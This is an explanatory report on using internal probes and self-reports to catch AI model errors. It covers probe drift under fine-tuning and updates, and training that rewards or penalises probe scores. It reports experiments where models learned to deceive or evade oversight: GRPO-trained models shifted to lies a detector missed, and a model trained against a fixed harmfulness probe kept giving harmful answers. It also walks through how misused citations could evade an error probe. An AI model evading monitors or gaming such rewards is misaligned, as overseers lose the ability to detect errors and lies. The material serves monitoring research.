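A report can explain what went wrong. A confession can name the instruction the model broke, while a probe's score of 0.9 might mean that a date is false, that a source doesn't exist or that the subject is obscure. Overseers can also read reports without access to hidden states. However, an internal signal can be available sooner, because most reports arrive only after the answer. [IDK] is an exception because the model can produce it in place of the wrong token.

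Besides missing errors, a model can report ones it didn't make, as the typists did when the computer inserted mistakes. Because a report is generated text, it also depends on how the overseer asks for it. Changing the wording of the request shifted the accuracy of some versions of the honest persona by up to 9 percentage points. A probe doesn't depend on a request, but it can fail without any visible sign. If it has learned to detect obscurity instead of error, it will keep producing plausible scores on a new subject, and it can't explain them to the overseer.

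A model's stated confidence and a probe on its hidden states can fail in different ways, so an overseer gains by using both. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, only 9% of errors escape both. If they always miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing. Training the model's stated confidence to copy the probe would make the two more likely to miss the same errors. Users would get confidence figures that better reflect the model's internal state, but an overseer who already reads the probe would learn little from them.

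Researchers could use existing tools to settle whether training a model to report errors also improves its internal error signal. They would collect a fixed set of right and wrong answers and run them through the model before and after the training. Each time, they would fit new probes on the same layers and test them on right and wrong answers to the same questions. The answers have to stay fixed because a model that has learned to report errors also answers differently, as Gemma's lost accuracy shows. If the trained model's own answers were used instead, a probe could score better only because the new errors were easier to spot.

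## What later training does to the signal

A probe that works on one version of a model may miss errors in the next, for any of three reasons.

In ordinary drift, training on something unrelated moves the hidden states, so the probe's direction no longer lines up with the difference between true and false statements. The information is still in the hidden states. In a shift of behaviour, the hidden states still mark the old errors, but the model now makes different errors that the probe never covered. For example, a model that used to invent court rulings might start citing real rulings for claims they don't support. In obfuscation, the model makes the same errors, but training has made their signal unreadable.

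An overseer who sees only that alarms have become rarer can't distinguish these cases from each other or from a real fall in errors. Two sets of checked statements can help: a fixed set written before the training, and a sample of what the model has written since.

| What happened | Old probe on fixed text | New probe on fixed text | Old probe on the model's new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | fails | works | fails |
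| Shift | works | works | fails |
| Obfuscation | fails | fails | fails |
| Fewer errors, nothing else | works | works | works |

Real updates can mix these cases. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the model works differently inside. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that a probe did much worse after researchers adapted a model's prompt, but that padding of the same length reduced the probe's performance similarly.

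### How hard training pushes on the signal

If an overseer only monitors the score, and nobody uses it to train or choose models, training has no tendency to raise or lower it. Drift can still make the probe less accurate, but only by accident. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest alarms is using the score to choose a model, which selects partly for accuracy and partly for errors that the probe misses.

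The pressure is stronger when the score decides which outputs training rewards, because training then reinforces any output that scores well, whatever the reason. The model has to produce such an output before training can reinforce it, so the effect depends heavily on how freely the model can explore.

Training has the strongest effect on the signal when gradients pass through the probe, because they give the direction in which to move every number in the hidden state. This is useful in the auxiliary probe loss, where labels make training raise the scores of false statements and lower those of true ones. But if developers simply penalise high scores, which requires no labels, training lowers the scores of false statements too, as if every statement had been labelled true.

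### Drift under ordinary fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest measurements of drift. Duan trained linear probes on two small models, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of update to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the LoRA matrices were added to a quantized model.

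The subject of the probe mattered as well. The changes below are medians over all the updates, including the harmless ones.

| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | −0.07 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | −0.10 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | −0.12 | 21% |
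| Requests a model should refuse | 0.99 | −0.005 | −0.03 | 8% |

The AUROC of the probe for high-stakes situations barely fell, but its recall at a strict threshold dropped by 12 percentage points. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the drop came mainly from drift in the models' representations.

After a model is updated, a probe's threshold can fail even if the probe still ranks cases about as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of probes for harmful requests to flag 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probes. The share of harmless requests flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures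 how well a probe ranks cases, never changed by more than 0.006.

In the earlier example with 1,000 entities, a change of that size would make most of the monitor's alarms false. With 1% false positives, nearly four in five alarms were correct. With 15%, at most about one in four would be, even if the probe caught all 50 inventions.

For detecting harmful requests, Shire and Kim brought false alarms back to about 1% without new labels by scoring stored harmless requests with the updated model and resetting the threshold. An overseer could do the same for errors, using stored statements that someone has already checked. However, the new threshold may not fit the updated model's own answers if the model now writes differently.

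None of these probes detects a model's own mistakes. Shire and Kim cite the closest case, a study of probes that predict the errors of models that handle both images and text. In that study, later training mostly moved all the scores up or down together, which kept their ranking but made the probabilities wrong.

A model's internal signal for truth may be one of the more stable signals under later training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The internal direction separating true from false statements hardly changed, while the direction linked to refusing requests changed more. But the statements were simple, such as which country a city is in, and the models hadn't written them.

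The angle between the old and new directions is a poor guide to how much worse the old probe performs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that later training rotated the direction for unsafe requests by 17° to 35°, yet the old probe's AUROC changed by only −0.01 to +0.03 on the main test. This is partly because a 35° rotation leaves 82% of the separation between unsafe and other requests along the old direction (cos 35° = 0.82), which can be enough if the two groups were far apart. Tsatsos also checked some models trained only by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the rewarded ones, and found that their hidden states were almost identical to those of the original models.

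### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The most direct test of using an error probe as a reward comes from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting and training models. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3 12B and fact-heavy prompts of the kind Obeso and colleagues had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, split Gemma's answers into about 5 million claims, checked them with web search, and found 23% unsupported.

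The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's hidden states. One finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The other two grade what the model does next, one for corrections and one for retractions.

Whenever a claim scored 0.7 or more during training, the model had to maintain, correct or retract it in a short passage. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processed this passage, and the grading probes scored the copy's hidden states. The reward also required the passage to be readable and specific. No gradient passed through the probes, so the model could increase its reward only by writing different text.

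The table shows averages per answer over three runs, calculated from the published results. Each answer contained about 60 claims. "Net repairs" is the number of false claims the model corrected or withdrew, minus the number of true claims it wrongly changed or withdrew.

| Setting | False claims | Net repairs | Left over | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – | 17.5 | – |
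| Original model, corrections inserted in the answer | 13.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections kept outside the answer | 15.8 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections inserted, best of 32 chosen | 9.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 58% |

The 58% reduction in false claims is for the whole system, with the probes running as the model writes. Only 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, 15.8 per answer instead of 17.5. Another 35 points come from inserting corrections into the text, which reduces mistakes in the rest of the answer. The last 13 come from repairing individual claims. The untrained model achieves a 31% reduction with the same probes and inserted corrections, so training accounts for a little under half of the total.

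The trained system also reaches 31% without inserted corrections. About two thirds of that consists of corrections it stores separately, so a reader who saw only the answer would get just 10%.

The probes could still read the error signal after training. They caught 62% of the false claims in ordinary answers before training and 61% afterwards, with about one false alarm per answer both times. The number of false claims they caught fell by 12%, and the number they missed fell by 7%. If the model had shifted to errors the probes couldn't detect, the number missed should have risen. The probes caught a smaller share, 56%, in the trained model's answers with inserted corrections. That may be partly because they skip the corrections, so any new mistake in one counts as missed.

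The grading probes, which supplied the reward, also kept working. They picked equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's hidden states or the frozen copy's.

However, this was an easy test for the error probe. Training rewarded the model for handling a flagged claim well, but not for writing a false claim that escaped the flag. If anything, a flag gave the model a chance to earn reward. The result is therefore encouraging for this design, but it is weaker evidence about training that penalizes flags.

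The training also made the model less likely to stand by true claims, which the headline result does not show. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by it in 29% to 44% of cases. The trained model almost never did, which is unsurprising, since standing by a claim earned no reward. Nearly every false alarm now damages a correct statement, and the model no longer serves as an independent check on the probes.

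In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, the model became incoherent. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, it corrected a detail, later said it knew of no such case, and then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

Gemini also did the grading, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. The probes probably learned some of its mistakes. If training had moved the model towards falsehoods that Gemini marks as true, the evaluation would have counted this as an improvement. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand, including both claim labels and correction grades, but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

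The researchers also looked for other side effects. Results on standard tests stayed about the same, the trained model made as many claims per answer as before, and Gemini chose its answers 50.9% of the time. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's own written verdicts as the reward instead of the probes, and the model began to hallucinate more, so reward from a poor judge can make hallucination worse.

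All of this comes from one company, Goodfire, using one model of moderate size, 360 training steps and one family of prompts. Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, calls the survival of the probes "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the outcome.

### Lie detectors used to label training data

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) gives a harsher test, because it rewarded successful lies more than the truth. It used 65,000 conversations in which an assistant receives some facts and a question about them, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. It trained a linear probe on 5% of the data as a lie detector, then simulated human raters who relied on the probe to choose between the answers.

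A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector missed 2, and a lie that it caught −1. With these values, raters preferred a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie about 12% of the time. The researchers then trained Llama models on the ratings by two methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and is trained towards the better ones. In DPO, the model is trained on the existing pairs of rated answers and doesn't write its own.

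| Training method and condition | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|
| GRPO, detector recall under about 70% | over 85% |
| GRPO, detector recall over 80% | under 25% |
| GRPO, recall about 68%, weakest KL penalty | up to 95% |
| GRPO, recall about 68%, strongest KL penalty | about 25% |
| DPO, realistic detector recall | under 25% |

Some of these figures come from *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research group that conducted the study. According to the summary, DPO models never lied more than 65% of the time, even with weak detectors.

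The GRPO result is more striking than it looks. If a model lied without regard to the detector, its average reward per lie would be

2·(1 − r) − 1·r = 2 − 3r

where r is the detector's recall. This beats the 1 point for honesty only if r is below one third. At a recall of 65%, such lies would earn 0.05 points on average, so honesty should win easily. The models lied in most of their answers anyway, because training had found the kinds of lie that get through. DPO gave the model far less chance to find them.

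When the detector's recall was above 80%, the data contained few undetected lies for the model to learn from. The KL penalty helped by keeping the model close to a mostly honest one, but it mattered much less when the detector was good.

The detector always read the hidden states of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the evasion must have been in the wording. The models shifted to lies that the detector missed and did not obfuscate their own hidden states. Using a frozen copy did not prevent this, although Goodfire says the frozen copy is why its model didn't learn to evade the probes. The difference in what the two experiments rewarded is probably at least as important.

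Many of the evasive answers still scored well above honest ones, just below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. The study used one artificial dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave suspect that larger models would need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, although detectors also tend to improve with model size.

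### Training directly against a probe

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), gradients do pass through the probe. The researchers penalised hidden states that the probe classified as harmful or dishonest, and compared a fixed probe with one they refitted as the model changed.

When the probe was kept fixed, the penalty for harmfulness fell to zero while the model kept giving harmful answers. New probes could still detect the harmfulness, so the model had not fully obfuscated it, but an overseer who relied on the old probe would have missed it.

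Refitting improved behaviour. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Linear probes trained afterwards detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before, but their test examples came from the same source as their training data. Behaviour also changed in unintended ways in the harmfulness experiments, where many answers turned into broken text and the models hardly ever refused outright.

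### From lies to honest mistakes

The evasion in these experiments didn't depend on an intent to hide anything, so it could also arise in a model that confabulates, which has no such intent. Training reinforces outputs that get more reward, and a false statement that triggers no alarm can get more reward whether or not the model represents it as false.

Suppose a legal assistant earns 1 point for an answer that cites a ruling and loses 2 if the probe raises an alarm, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The probe catches 80% of invented rulings but only 20% of real rulings cited for the wrong point. The average reward is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 for an invented ruling and 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 for a misused real one, so training will favour misused rulings. If the two errors were equally common at first and misused rulings then replaced all the invented ones, alarms on errors would fall by 60% while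 the number of errors stayed the same.

Honest error is harder to address than lying in one respect, because the lying models had access to the truth and could always have reported it. A model that doesn't know the ruling can only admit this or guess, and according to Kalai and colleagues, most tests already reward guessing more. Penalizing alarms from the probe makes admission more attractive only for the guesses that the probe catches. Some reward for "I don't know" would help with the guesses it misses.

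Detector recall is also a concern here. The LoRA probe for Llama 70B caught 72% of invented entities at a 10% false-positive rate, and Goodfire's probes caught about 61% of false claims. These figures are close to or below the recall at which GRPO produced mostly lies. The threshold for factual errors will be different, and nobody has measured it. The KL penalty may also be less useful, since it would keep the model close to an original that confabulates.

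The strength of the incentive doesn't carry over. The lie-detector experiment gave double the reward for an undetected lie. If a true claim and an undetected false one earn the same reward, a model that knows the truth gains nothing by making the false one.

### Safeguards and their costs

A developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which protects the score from changes in the trained model's hidden states, whether from drift or from training pressure. This requires a second model in memory and a second pass through the text. Because the copy receives only the text, the probe misses any information about errors that is present only in the trained model's hidden states, and it can't catch errors that look harmless in the text. It may also flag facts that the trained model learned after the copy was made.

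Developers can also keep some probes out of training and use them only to check the result, as Cundy and Gleave recommend for lie detectors. This requires dividing the labelled data, which leaves less for each probe. A reserved probe that learns from the same labels as one used in training may share its gaps, so it should have different text and ideally a different source of labels. It also stops being an independent check once developers use it to choose between training runs.

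Refitting the probe deals with drift. This takes little work if the developer has kept the old labelled text, because the updated model only has to read it again. But that text contains the old model's errors, so to cover a shift in behaviour, someone has to label what the model writes now, and do so again after each major update. Judging by the probing studies, a few hundred labels may be enough for short answers. Long answers with many kinds of claim probably need far more.

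Of these measures, only audits against checked facts can reveal errors that no probe covers. The audits have to include a random sample of unflagged claims. In the earlier example with 1,000 entities, 1.7% of the unflagged ones were invented. A sample of 500 unflagged entities would contain about 9 invented ones at that rate and about 20 if the rate had risen to 4%, a difference that is usually large enough to notice.

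Automatic checking makes such an audit affordable, but a person still has to review the results. Prasad and colleagues report that Gemini's web search costs $35 per thousand requests, so one request for each of 500 claims would cost less than $20. But the web-search labels in Obeso and colleagues' experiment wrongly marked 16% of unchanged entities as false. At that rate, the search would flag about 80 true claims along with 7 of the 9 real errors, and a person would have to check them all. If the same automatic checker also labelled the probe's training data, the person should also check some of the claims it accepted, because the probe is likely to miss the same errors as the checker.
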